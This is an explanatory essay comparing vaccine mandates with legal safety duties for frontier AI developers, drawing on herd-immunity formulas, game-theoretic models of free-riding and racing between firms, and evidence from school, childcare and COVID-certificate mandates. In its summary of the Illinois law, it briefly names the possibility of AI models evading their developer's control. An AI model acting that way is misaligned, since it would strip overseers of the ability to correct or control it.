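# Lessons from vaccine mandate design for requiring safety measures from AI developers

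## What vaccine mandates require and what AI developers are asked to do

A vaccine mandate is a legal rule that attaches a consequence to remaining unvaccinated, such as exclusion from school, a fine or a lost payment. Most mandates concern children, so parents usually decide whether to comply. US states require a list of vaccines for school enrollment. About half of European Union countries have some kind of mandate, according to *Unity in Diversity and Diversity in Unity*, a survey of their policies. Mandates seldom involve force. *How Mandatory Can We Make Vaccination?* treats a mandate as removing permission to refuse, though people can still disobey it.

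Governments have recently begun to place legal duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These duties concern safety measures, meaning burdensome steps to reduce the risk a model poses to others. Compulsion is worth considering for both vaccination and AI safety because whoever takes the precaution bears the burden, while other people receive part of the benefit. Governments have compelled vaccination for generations and AI safety measures for little more than a year, so vaccine mandates offer far more evidence, provided the analogy holds.

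### Coverage and the herd immunity threshold

Coverage is the share of a population that has had the required vaccine doses. How high it needs to be depends on how contagious the disease is. Epidemiologists express this as R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, the same case infects only R₀ × (1 − p) people, since the other contacts cannot catch the disease. An outbreak dies out once that number falls below 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for p gives the herd immunity threshold, the immune share above which an infection cannot keep spreading:

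threshold = 1 − 1/R₀

*Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* gives the usual range of R₀ for measles as 12 to 18, with wide variation between settings. At an R₀ of 15, the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/15, so 93.3% of people must be immune. A higher share must be vaccinated, because the vaccine fails in a few recipients. If it protects 97% of recipients, required coverage is 93.3% divided by 0.97, or about 96%.

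The required coverage is sensitive to the vaccine's effectiveness. *Measles Vaccination Coverage and Anti-Measles Herd Immunity Levels in the World* assumes that two doses protect 95% of recipients and one dose 92%. At those rates, required coverage with two doses rises to about 98%, and giving everyone only one dose would still leave the population short of the herd immunity threshold.

Measles leaves very little room for refusal, and refusals in the United States now exceed it. In the 2025–26 school year, 92.4% of kindergartners had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners*. Six years earlier the figure was 95.2%. *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026), from Georgetown University's health policy center CCF, reports that all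 but 11 states are now below 95%. It attributes the whole rise in exemptions over those years to nonmedical exemptions, which let parents skip a required vaccine on religious or personal grounds.

National averages can also mislead, because the formula holds only where people mix evenly, and unvaccinated families tend to live near one another. *Convergence on Coercion* (Attwell and Hannah, 2022) describes Australian data released in 2013 that put coverage in some areas as low as 50%. Nationally, about 92% of five-year-olds were fully up to date with their vaccines around that time.

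AI safety has no counterpart to R₀. An immune child helps protect others from the virus, but one company's careful testing does little to make a rival's untested model less dangerous. Preventing the worst harms could require every frontier developer to comply.

### Why some people remain unvaccinated

Some parents are complacent: they have no objection to a vaccine but have not got round to it. Others face practical barriers. The clinic may be far away or shut when they are free, or nobody may have told them a dose is due. Committed refusers object to vaccination and will give something up to avoid it.

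Attwell's earlier work with the philosopher Mark Navin, *Childhood Vaccination Mandates* (2019), uses a similar division. It first separates problems of access from problems of acceptance. Within the acceptance group, it distinguishes "rusted on" non-vaccinators from hesitant parents who might still change their behavior. The line between those two is blurry, and Attwell and Navin refer to "more or less committed" refusal.

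A penalty affects each of these people differently. It gives a complacent parent a reason to book the appointment this week. One Italian health ministry official told Attwell and Hannah that part of the public needs an institution with authority to tell it what to do. If a family cannot reach a clinic, the penalty punishes them for being poor or badly served, unless the government also fixes the access problem. French officials had the opposite worry in 2017, because they had seen research suggesting that disadvantaged families would stop vaccinating if compulsion ended. A committed refuser may pay the penalty and still not vaccinate, or look for an exemption.

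Companies plausibly fall into much the same groups, although this is conjecture. One developer may test too little because no executive has made testing a priority. A smaller one may lack the staff or be unable to find a qualified outside evaluator. A third may have decided that a delay would let competitors get ahead. A vaccine mandate can raise coverage a good deal by moving only the complacent, even if no refuser changes their mind. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so one committed refuser among them could be running one of the most capable systems in the world.

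### What governments ask of frontier developers

The measures fall into four groups: testing, security, incident reporting and delay. Testing means checking before release whether a model can do serious damage. The Illinois frontier AI law gives an idea of what testers look for. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by lawyers at the firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as concerned with models that give expert-level help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's control. Good tests take skilled people, computing power and time.

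Security chiefly means protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A thief who copies them has the model. Incident reporting requires a developer to tell the government when something has gone badly wrong. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours and California 15 days, according to Levi and colleagues. Filing the report takes little effort, but the embarrassment and scrutiny that follow may harm the developer.

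Delaying a release is the safety measure a competing company has most reason to resist, because its rivals continue their work while it waits. It is also the measure the new state laws do least to compel. Illinois requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new model, but this requirement does not make the release depend on what the assessments find.

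The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act take effect on January 1, 2027, but the Illinois act does not require developers to publish a safety framework or hire an independent auditor each year until January 1, 2028.

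Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of September 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The three state laws are similar enough that another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, calls them a de facto national standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under a vaccine mandate, a health department names the vaccine and the number of doses, and trials have measured how well the vaccine works. The state AI laws instead mostly require a developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach for SB 53, arguing that AI changes too fast for anyone to know yet which detailed rules would work. The companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design the precautions, makes them disclose their evidence,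 and gives government bodies the means to check it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, likewise calls mandated transparency the right place to start.

That is a reasonable response to ignorance, but it lets a developer comply fully with a weak plan. Doctors know that two doses of measles vaccine are about 97% effective, but regulators have no comparable figure for any safety framework.

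California may move closer to the vaccine model. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency shutdown powers for the state, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The plan is not yet law.

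### The parts of a mandate

Vaccine mandates in two countries can have very little in common, so Attwell and Navin break mandates down into scope, sanctions, severity and selectivity, which together produce a fifth property, salience. Their terms fit AI rules reasonably well. The Illinois act is the example here because its duties are the most extensive of the three state laws.

**Scope** is the set of vaccines a mandate covers. France expanded its mandate from three vaccines to eleven for children born from 2018 onward. One reason was that parents under the old mandate could not easily follow the distinction between mandatory and recommended vaccines, and uptake of the recommended ones lagged by as much as ten percent, Attwell and Hannah report. In an AI law, scope is the set of safety measures a developer must take. The Illinois act requires a risk framework, security for unreleased weights,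 incident reports and an audit, but not a waiting period before release. If companies respond as French parents did, they may treat whatever the law omits as optional.

**Sanctions** are the consequences of not complying. California keeps unvaccinated children out of school. In Illinois, the attorney general can sue an AI developer for civil penalties, but the developer keeps its right to sell the model.

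**Severity** is how much the sanction hurts. Under a law that Australia's parliament passed in November 2015, families who do not vaccinate their children and have no medical exemption lose cash benefits and childcare subsidies. A family that depends on those payments will feel the loss far more than a rich one. A fine also hurts a rich company less, and the Illinois maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is small for a business that spends billions on computing.

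**Selectivity** covers the exemptions a mandate allows and how strictly officials enforce it. California abolished its personal belief exemption in 2015 and kept only the medical one. The Illinois act applies its heaviest duties only to developers above certain levels of revenue and computing power.

**Salience** is the total burden the mandate puts on someone who does not comply. *Consolidating a research agenda for vaccine mandates* (Attwell, Rizzi and Paul, 2022) describes it as the combined effect of the other four, which determines whether a mandate will push a given person to vaccinate. Salience can fall a long way while the law still requires vaccination, as it did in Italy. Italian law required four vaccines for school entry until a court ruled in 1999 that the right to education came first. Fines remained, but almost everyone Attwell and Hannah interviewed considered them ineffective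 and poorly enforced. By then, vaccination was close to voluntary in practice. In 2017 the government extended the requirement to ten vaccines, restored exclusion for the youngest children and kept the fines.

The salience of the Illinois act will be low at first. In 2027 a large developer must file a disclosure statement and protect whistleblowers, and the expensive duties begin a year later. How much those duties burden developers can't be determined from the statute alone, because it will depend on what the auditors examine and whether the attorney general ever sues. *More Convergence on Coercion* (Attwell and Hannah, 2026), a review of the field, warns that vaccination policies on paper often differ considerably from practice, and that large datasets of such policies usually omit implementation.

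### How researchers measure a mandate's effect

Comparing vaccination coverage before and after a new law can overstate the law's effect. In California, a 2012 law required parents to see a medical professional before claiming a personal belief exemption, and coverage was already rising when the state abolished that exemption in 2015. Some of the later increase might have happened anyway. The better studies use a comparison group, and research on mandates often builds one in one of two ways.

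Difference-in-differences estimates a policy's effect by taking the change in vaccination coverage in places that adopted the policy and subtracting the change over the same period in places that did not. If coverage rose by 5 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. The estimate is sound only if coverage would have changed by the same amount in both groups had neither changed its law.

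Researchers can use synthetic control when a single place, such as California, changes its policy. They take a weighted average of other states, choosing weights that make its vaccination coverage closely match California's in the years before the law. The estimated effect is the difference in coverage between California and this average after the law. The estimate is reliable only if the earlier match was close and nothing else affected coverage in California or the other states at the same time.

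Both methods need a comparison group that the policy did not affect. Vaccine researchers have had fifty states and dozens of countries to choose from. But the large frontier developers offer their models nationwide, so the California, New York and Illinois laws together cover nearly all of the American ones. A researcher studying the effects of those laws will struggle to find a comparable company that was not subject to them.

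## Free-riding among parents and among AI developers

Free-riding means benefiting from other people's precautions without taking them oneself. A parent free-rides by leaving a child unvaccinated and relying on other families' vaccinations to keep measles away. A developer could do something similar by rushing a new system while its competitors spend months on testing. Researchers have studied both situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They can check the vaccination models against decades of data on parents' behavior, but the models of AI developers are newer and there is almost no data to check them against.

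### The vaccination game

Bauch and Earn (2004) modeled how many parents would vaccinate if each considered only their own child. The vaccine may cause a harmful side effect, while refusing it does harm only if the child later catches the disease. Let r be the perceived risk from the vaccine divided by the perceived risk from an infection, so an r of 0.1 means that parents think the vaccine is a tenth as dangerous as the disease. Let π be the chance that an unvaccinated child eventually catches the disease. If one infection counts as one unit of harm, a parent expects r units of harm from vaccinating and π from refusing, and so vaccinates when r is less than π.

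The value of π depends on what other parents do. Suppose the vaccine works perfectly and a share p of newborns receive it. In the long run the disease settles at a level where each case infects exactly one other person. A case would infect R₀ people if everyone were susceptible, so this happens when a share 1/R₀ of the population is still susceptible. All of these people are unvaccinated, and the unvaccinated make up 1 − p of the population. The fraction of unvaccinated people who have so far escaped infection is therefore 1/R₀ divided by 1 − p. In the model people die at the same rate whether or not they have had the disease, so this is also the fraction who escape it for life. The rest catch it:

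π = 1 − 1/(R₀(1 − p))

When π is above r, more parents vaccinate, and this pushes π down. If it drops below r, the next parents refuse and it rises again. Coverage settles where the two are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Setting π equal to r and solving for p gives the equilibrium coverage:

p* = 1 − 1/(R₀(1 − r))

The formula differs from the herd immunity threshold only by the factor 1 − r, and any r above zero puts coverage below the threshold. For measles with an R₀ of 15, the threshold is 93.3%. If r is 0.1, coverage settles at 1 − 1/13.5, or 92.6%. If r is 0.5, it settles at 1 − 1/7.5, or 86.7%. Once r exceeds 0.933, nobody vaccinates, because the chance of infection is at most 0.933 even in an unvaccinated population. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016), a review of such models, gives the same formula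 and concludes that parents acting only on self-interest can't eliminate a disease. At the threshold an unvaccinated child faces no risk of infection, so a selfish parent has no reason to accept any risk from the vaccine.

Bauch and Earn also found that a rise in perceived vaccine risk tends to reduce coverage more for highly contagious diseases such as measles, and that coverage is hard to restore even after the fear has passed. The formula for π implies that parents have less reason to vaccinate as coverage nears its old level. Suppose a scare has driven coverage to zero and r then returns to 0.1. The first parents to vaccinate avoid a 93% chance of infection. That chance falls to 33% when coverage reaches 90%, and to 17% at 92%, which is not far above r.

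A mandate penalizes parents who refuse. If parents consider the penalty f times as bad as an infection, they vaccinate when r is below π + f. Coverage then reaches the herd immunity threshold once f is as large as r. A small penalty is enough for parents who see little danger in the vaccine. Committed refusers may believe the vaccine is worse than the disease, in which case the penalty would have to exceed the harm they expect from an infection.

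### How well the game describes parents

Balabanova and Duong (2024) note in *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination* that the vaccination game assumes everyone has the same information and uses it in the same way, and that a change in their choices affects coverage at once. Real parents disagree about the risks. *Statistical physics of vaccination* describes a version that divides the population into believers and skeptics, with skeptics thinking the vaccine is more dangerous and the disease less dangerous than believers do. With figures that resemble measles, even a moderate proportion of skeptics can pull total coverage well below the threshold. As skeptics' fear grows, their vaccination rate can stay high until perceived risk reaches a certain level, then suddenly fall to zero.

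Some people behave as the game predicts, at least in a laboratory. *Using game theory to examine incentives in influenza vaccination behavior* reports an experiment in which participants could spend points on a vaccine. The "young" players spread more infection, as young people do with real influenza, so vaccinating them was the better way to protect the "elderly" players. When the experimenters paid each player according to their own points, more elderly than young players got vaccinated. But people spending points in a game have less at stake than parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child.

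Outside the laboratory, the evidence for free-riding is mixed. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review, defines free-riding more strictly, as refusing a vaccination whose drawbacks for a person outweigh its benefits to them but not its combined benefits to them and others. It finds support for this motive in vaccination studies, along with effects of trust, social norms, misinformation and mandates. Under some conditions, people may be willing to vaccinate if enough others do, which is the reverse of free-riding. The simple game also does not easily explain why some populations have kept a disease away for long periods through voluntary vaccination.

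Free-riding is only part of the reason vaccination coverage falls short. Some parents are complacent and forget appointments, and others can't reach a clinic, so they aren't deliberately relying on other people's immunity. Companies employ people to calculate commercial advantage, so a model of self-interested choice may describe AI developers better than it describes parents.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

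Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examine when two profit-seeking AI companies would slow down without a government making them. Each company chooses a development speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (the fastest it can go), and can change it at any time. Meanwhile, a safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

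Risk depends only on the more capable firm. There is no danger while that firm's capability is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard tends to grow as capability moves further past it. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because the existing model stays above the threshold until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

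Two patterns of behavior matter most. In racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In pacing, they keep level with the safety threshold once they are both on it, and a leader may wait for its rival to catch up. Which of these is stable depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize in a single number, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
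- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The two cutoffs reflect how much a firm loses by slowing down. A firm that paces instead of racing gives up 1 − g of capability growth per unit of time. If both firms slow down, each loses α on its own missing growth but recovers β because its rival also grows more slowly. A firm that slows alone loses the full α. Between the two cutoffs, the danger is great enough to justify slowing together but too small to justify slowing alone.

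One of the paper's examples falls in that range. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and Fudenberg and Koh set the effective hazard at 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Slowing down reduces its earnings by only about 1.5%, but a firm that maximizes profit still won't do it.

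The vaccination game has no such middle range. Its only equilibrium is always below the herd immunity threshold, and coverage would return to that equilibrium if a mandate ended. If the AI industry is in the middle range, firms might need a government only to move them from racing to pacing, after which each would have its own reason to continue. This would be a considerable advantage over vaccine mandates.

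Pacing also requires firms to see what their rivals are doing. In an extension of the model, a firm's rival can't see a new capability until the firm deploys it. The firm can use that lag to build a lead before its rival reacts, so at moderate levels of danger, a long enough lag makes pacing unsustainable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator track their internal research.

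The model has only two firms, and they agree about the danger. Safety improves at a speed they can't influence, so neither can spend money to raise the threshold. They care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. Since they don't, companies might race at a level of danger the public wouldn't accept. Nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for real developers, so we don't know which of the three ranges applies.

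### What one company's delay achieved

A recent decision by Anthropic suggests how much one company can accomplish alone. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several American competitors soon voiced support. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

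A delay of at least 42 days gains perhaps 3 days. This is a forecast that no one will be able to check directly, but a small gain would be expected if the danger depends on the most advanced developer and others are close behind. Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continues during the delay.

The delay could still be worth more than those few days. Six weeks of work may make the next model harder to steal or better behaved. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's slowdown can also start a lasting period of joint pacing if the rival slows down too. If no rival slows down, Anthropic bears the whole commercial cost for a very small reduction in risk. A parent who vaccinates while others refuse is in a much better position, because the child is still protected.

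### Developers and the companies that use their models

Developers can also leave safety work to their own customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist company, such as a healthcare firm, that adapts it and brings it to market. The developer moves first. Each company can pay to make the product safer or more capable, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

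In the paper's basic example, the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and a company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units, for a total of 0.5. Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds that level, but the developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.4. The developer would then earn half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost, which is more than its earlier profit of 0.1875 (0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in cost). It therefore stops contributing, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

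Stricter rules on both companies have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the total to 1, each adds 0.5. Each then earns 0.5 from safety at a cost of 0.25. Safety doubles, and each company's profit from it rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. They would not reach this result voluntarily, because each would do better by cutting back once the other had committed, which regulation prevents.

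Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire if costs are quadratic, as they are in this example, and if both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in their model.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one developer that supplies several competing businesses. The developer invests in safety first, then negotiates a fee with each business, and the businesses can add their own safety training. Only the businesses lose money directly from accidents, but the developer can charge more for a safer model.

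Competition generally makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer, however, may invest too little, because its work makes every customer's product safer but it negotiates with each customer separately and isn't paid for the full benefit. The businesses would together be willing to pay for more, but none has reason to cover the cost for all. This is free-riding among the developer's customers, and Tsoy notes that a subsidy to the developer might help. Minimum safety standards also work in this model, although a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

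Weak standards don't backfire in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modeling competition and bargaining directly. Bargaining is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Laufer and colleagues also let the companies negotiate their revenue shares and still found backfiring. The customer's response when the developer cuts back probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' example, an unregulated specialist adds 0.25 however little the developer has done, so only a legal minimum guarantees that someone will make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, businesses already top up the developer's work to the level that suits them, so a minimum below that level changes nothing.

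Both models support placing duties on the developer, as the California, New York and Illinois laws do. But neither includes rival frontier developers in its main analysis, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. One of Tsoy's examples is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. The agency has good reason to prevent that, but much less reason to pay to prevent the theft of a model's weights, since most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

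### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

| | Vaccination | Frontier AI | Consequence for a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits from a precaution | The child and other people | The developer and other people, including rivals | Both leave room for free-riding |
| Who decides | Millions of families | A handful of companies | Regulators can deal with each company individually |
| How precautions combine | Each vaccinated child adds to coverage | One careless developer may cause the worst harm alone | High compliance may not be enough |
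| Private return | Strong protection for the child | Fewer accidents, but lost sales if a release is late | Developers may need a stronger incentive |
| Rivalry | Almost none | Direct competition for customers | The rule should bind competitors at the same time |

The small number of AI developers should in principle reduce free-riding. Balabanova and Duong extend the vaccination game by letting a share ε of the population change its choice together. Members of such a group benefit from the infections it prevents, so they have more reason to vaccinate than parents who decide alone. With Bauch and Earn's formula for π, equilibrium coverage becomes 1 − (1 − ε)/(R₀(1 − r)), up to the herd immunity threshold. If R₀ is 15 and r is 0.1, coverage stops at 92.6% when millions of families decide separately, but ten equal groups, each deciding as one, would reach the threshold of 93.3% without a mandate.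 A large AI developer is in a similar position to one of these groups, because it would bear a noticeable share of the harm from any disaster it helped to cause.

Competition makes voluntary restraint harder for AI developers than for parents. When neighbors skip a vaccination, a family faces only a slightly higher risk of infection. A developer that delays a release may lose customers, perhaps permanently, to a competitor that doesn't. But competition could also make a mandate easier to accept. If a law delays every competitor equally, no company loses its place, so developers that would never slow down alone might support it. Vaccine refusers have no comparable reason to support a mandate. A competitor outside the law's reach would undermine developers' support for the law, because it could take customers from the companies the law delays.

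The analogy fails most seriously for the gravest harms, which one careless developer could cause however careful the others are. Other AI harms add up much as infections do. If each of five companies stops its chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice, each prevents some injuries whatever the others do. A mandate modeled on vaccination suits these cumulative harms better.

### Whether free-riding justifies compulsion

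Even for vaccines, free-riding may be a weaker reason for a mandate than it first appears. The economists Brian Albrecht and Shruti Rajagopalan raised this objection about COVID-19 in *Inframarginal Externalities* (2023). Much of a vaccine's benefit goes to the person who receives it, so people with enough reason to vaccinate for their own sake will do so without a law, which also gives those around them some protection. A mandate adds only the protection from vaccinating the remaining holdouts, which may be too little to justify compelling everyone.

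The vaccination game gives this objection considerable support. When R₀ is 15 and r is 0.1, voluntary choice leaves 7.4% of people unvaccinated, and a tenth of them eventually catch the disease. That is 0.74% of the population, compared with 93.3% if nobody vaccinated. Selfish parents therefore prevent more than 99% of infections, and about 93% even when r is 0.5.

For measles, the remaining 0.74% still matters because it comes to about 30,000 infections a year in a country with 4 million annual births. The calculation also leaves out babies too young for the vaccine and people who can't have it for medical reasons, who depend entirely on the immunity of others. Albrecht and Rajagopalan chose a case that suits their argument, since COVID-19 vaccines were much less effective at stopping transmission than the measles vaccine is.

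The objection applies to AI safety measures in proportion to how much they benefit the developer. A company has its own reasons to prevent embarrassing errors, so a mandate might add little there. But a catastrophe could do many times more damage to everyone else than to the developer, which can lose at most its own business. Self-interest therefore falls much further short of producing the needed precautions against catastrophe than it does with measles vaccination.

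The philosophers Roland Pierik and Marcel Verweij, whose book *Inducing Immunity?* (2024) defends some forms of compulsion, reply with an argument from fairness. People produce herd immunity together, each accepting a small burden, and someone who benefits from it while refusing to contribute takes advantage of the others. The argument applies even when coverage is so high that one more refusal makes no measurable difference.

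Fairness has limits as a reason to compel vaccination. It applies to parents who think the vaccine is safe but leave other families to take the small remaining risk. Parents who refuse because they believe the vaccine is dangerous aren't trying to free-ride, and may not regard herd immunity as a benefit. Fairness also may not require vaccination specifically, since a refuser could offer to contribute in another way, such as by paying.

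Free-riding would be more plainly unfair among AI developers than among parents in one respect, because a company that races while its competitors wait shares in whatever safety their restraint provides and may also take their customers. But a duty to do one's fair share depends on others doing theirs. There is no industry-wide slowdown yet, and Anthropic's rivals can reply that they never agreed to the slowdown Anthropic began. A law binding every frontier developer would remove that excuse, because a company that evaded it would profit from a burden its competitors had actually taken on.

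## Making access depend on compliance

A law that binds every developer still has to give each one a reason to obey. Vaccine mandates most often rely on conditional access, which means that only those who comply can enter something valued, such as a school or a market. Parents who want a school place for their child have to show the school a vaccination record, so health officials don't have to search for unvaccinated children or take their parents to court.

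### What makes a gate strong

This kind of mandate needs few inspectors because whoever controls entry also enforces it. A school already collects documents from every new pupil, so one more adds little work. But gatekeepers have their own interests and may not always enforce the rule. In November 2021, Germany made employers check that anyone entering a workplace had proof of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test. *Sickness absence due to mandatory COVID-19 certificates in the workplace* reports that a third of companies did not follow the rule consistently at first, and estimates that workers took about 2 million days of sick leave to avoid it between October 2021 and February 2022.

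How hard a gate pushes depends on what lies behind it and on what else is available. In the vaccination game, a mandate adds a penalty, f, to the harm that refusers expect from infection. With a gate, that penalty is the value of entry, V, minus the value of the family's best alternative, A:

f = V − A

A family that needs childcare to keep two jobs has a large V and a small A. For a family with a grandparent at home, A may be close to V, which leaves almost no penalty. Some gates also accept other proof, such as a negative test. The penalty then can't exceed the burden of getting that proof, because anyone who dislikes the vaccine more than that will take the test.

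Similarly, losing a market costs a company the profit it would have made there, minus whatever it can earn by using its models and computers some other way.

### School entry

School entry is the most familiar case of making access depend on vaccination, but researchers have measured its effect poorly. A systematic review of work up to March 2019 found only 20 usable studies, 18 of them from the United States. Ten compared vaccination coverage before and after a new rule but had no comparison group, and seven compared different places or groups at a single point in time. None of the 20 accounted for how strictly schools enforced the rule.

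Only four of the 20 studies concerned entry to school at around age five to seven. All four reported an increase in vaccination or in the paperwork that proves it. In one, which examined a mandate from 1970, coverage rose for every vaccine, including one the mandate did not require. Parents who came to a clinic for one vaccine may have accepted another, or something other than the mandate may have raised coverage for all of them. Governments often ran awareness campaigns or made vaccines easier to get around the same time, and researchers seldom separated the effects of those efforts from the effect of the mandate.

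The other 16 studies examined American vaccine requirements for adolescents. For well-accepted vaccines, such as hepatitis B and the tetanus and whooping cough booster, mandates were associated with higher coverage regardless of the data or method used. Some studies found larger gains where coverage had been low. Rules that required only education about a vaccine did not raise uptake. This gives some reason to doubt that AI laws requiring only disclosure will be enough, though a developer's disclosures also reach regulators and competitors.

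The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer, was an exception. It had become politically contentious, and four studies found no increase in vaccination from HPV mandates or education requirements aimed at girls. A later mandate for both sexes preceded a rise in vaccination among boys, but insurance coverage for boys expanded at the same time. School was worth as much to these families as to any others, so their weak response must have come from stronger objections, easier ways to opt out or lax enforcement, but the studies don't show which.

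### Childcare entry in Australia

Australia provides better evidence because its states made childcare conditional on vaccination in different years. New South Wales acted first, in 2014, but accepted conscientious objections until 2018. Victoria and Queensland followed in 2016, and South Australia and Western Australia in 2019. Burns, Bhoyroo and colleagues (2023) describe this sequence in *The Impact of the No Jab No Play and No Jab No Pay Legislation*, a review of research on the laws.

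In *Do Vaccine Mandates on Childcare Services Work?*, Toll and Li (2022) estimated the effect of the states' childcare laws, known as No Jab No Play, from the laws' different starting dates. Their data run from January 2016 to December 2019. The federal law on withheld benefits also took effect in January 2016, but it applied in every state, so it should not distort a comparison between states very much.

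Coverage rose by about 1 percentage point after the childcare laws took effect, but some of that would have happened anyway. After adjusting for national trends and regional differences, Toll and Li estimate that the laws raised coverage in their second year by 0.56 percentage points for one-year-olds, 1.15 for two-year-olds and 0.71 for five-year-olds. The first-year effects were smaller, and the effect for one-year-olds was indistinguishable from zero.

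These gains look larger when compared with the share of children who were not fully vaccinated. In 2016, that share was 8.8% of two-year-olds, so a gain of 1.15 percentage points represents about one in eight of them.

The laws worked least well where refusal was most entrenched. Toll and Li found no clear effect in the richest areas or in those with the lowest vaccination coverage, where outbreaks can spread most easily. Burns and colleagues note that unvaccinated children in rich areas are more likely to have parents who object to vaccines, while poorer families more often have trouble reaching a clinic. Rich parents can also pay for a nanny. Some of the 31 non-vaccinating parents interviewed in northern New South Wales talked of relying on relatives, sharing childcare informally or cutting back on work.

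Burns and colleagues found the same split between complacent parents and committed refusers at a hospital clinic. Among parents of under-vaccinated children, 89% of those who accepted vaccines planned to catch up so that their child could enroll in early education, compared with about half of those who were hesitant. Seven months later, the children of hesitant parents were still less likely to be fully vaccinated.

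The University of Western Australia's *Study finds impacts of no jab no pay/no play polices overstated* (2020) describes research suggesting that Australia's laws made little difference. Vaccination coverage was already rising before 2016 and kept rising with no notable change. But the data ended in 2017, before two of the five states had acted, and an effect of 1 percentage point or less would be easy to miss in a rising trend. The result therefore doesn't really contradict Toll and Li's.

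### COVID certificates

The EU introduced a digital certificate for crossing borders on July 1, 2021, and 15 of its 27 members went on to require it for domestic activities such as indoor events, according to *Do vaccination-based access restriction policies curb hesitancy?* (Letta, Nurchis and colleagues, 2026). France announced its domestic scheme on July 12, Italy on July 22 and Germany on August 10.

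Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake, health outcomes, and the economy*, estimated how many people would have had a first dose by the end of 2021 without these schemes. They treated the vaccine like a new product spreading through a population. If x is the share of people who have had a dose, the share added each day is:

(1 − x/K) × (p + qx)

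K is the share of people who will ever take the vaccine, p is the rate at which people decide on their own to take it, and q reflects how strongly they follow others. Oliu-Barton and colleagues fitted all three to data from the 100 days before each announcement, then projected the curve to December 31.

For France, the ceiling is estimated at 65.8% and q at 0.030, with p close to zero. When the French government announced the certificate, 53.8% of the population had had a dose, and the formula predicts a further 0.3 percentage points that day. Once 64% have had a dose, it predicts only 0.05 points a day, because few willing people are left. The formula predicts 65.2% by the end of the year, but 78.2% of French people had had a dose by then. Oliu-Barton and colleagues attribute the 13.0-point difference to the certificate. The same calculation gives 9.7 points for Italy and 6.2 for Germany.

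France's certificate therefore prompted more than a third of those who would otherwise have ended the year without a dose to get vaccinated, even though that group includes children too young for the vaccine. That is far more than Australia's one in eight. The COVID-19 vaccine was new and many people had not made up their minds, whereas Australian parents of an unvaccinated five-year-old had had years to decide.

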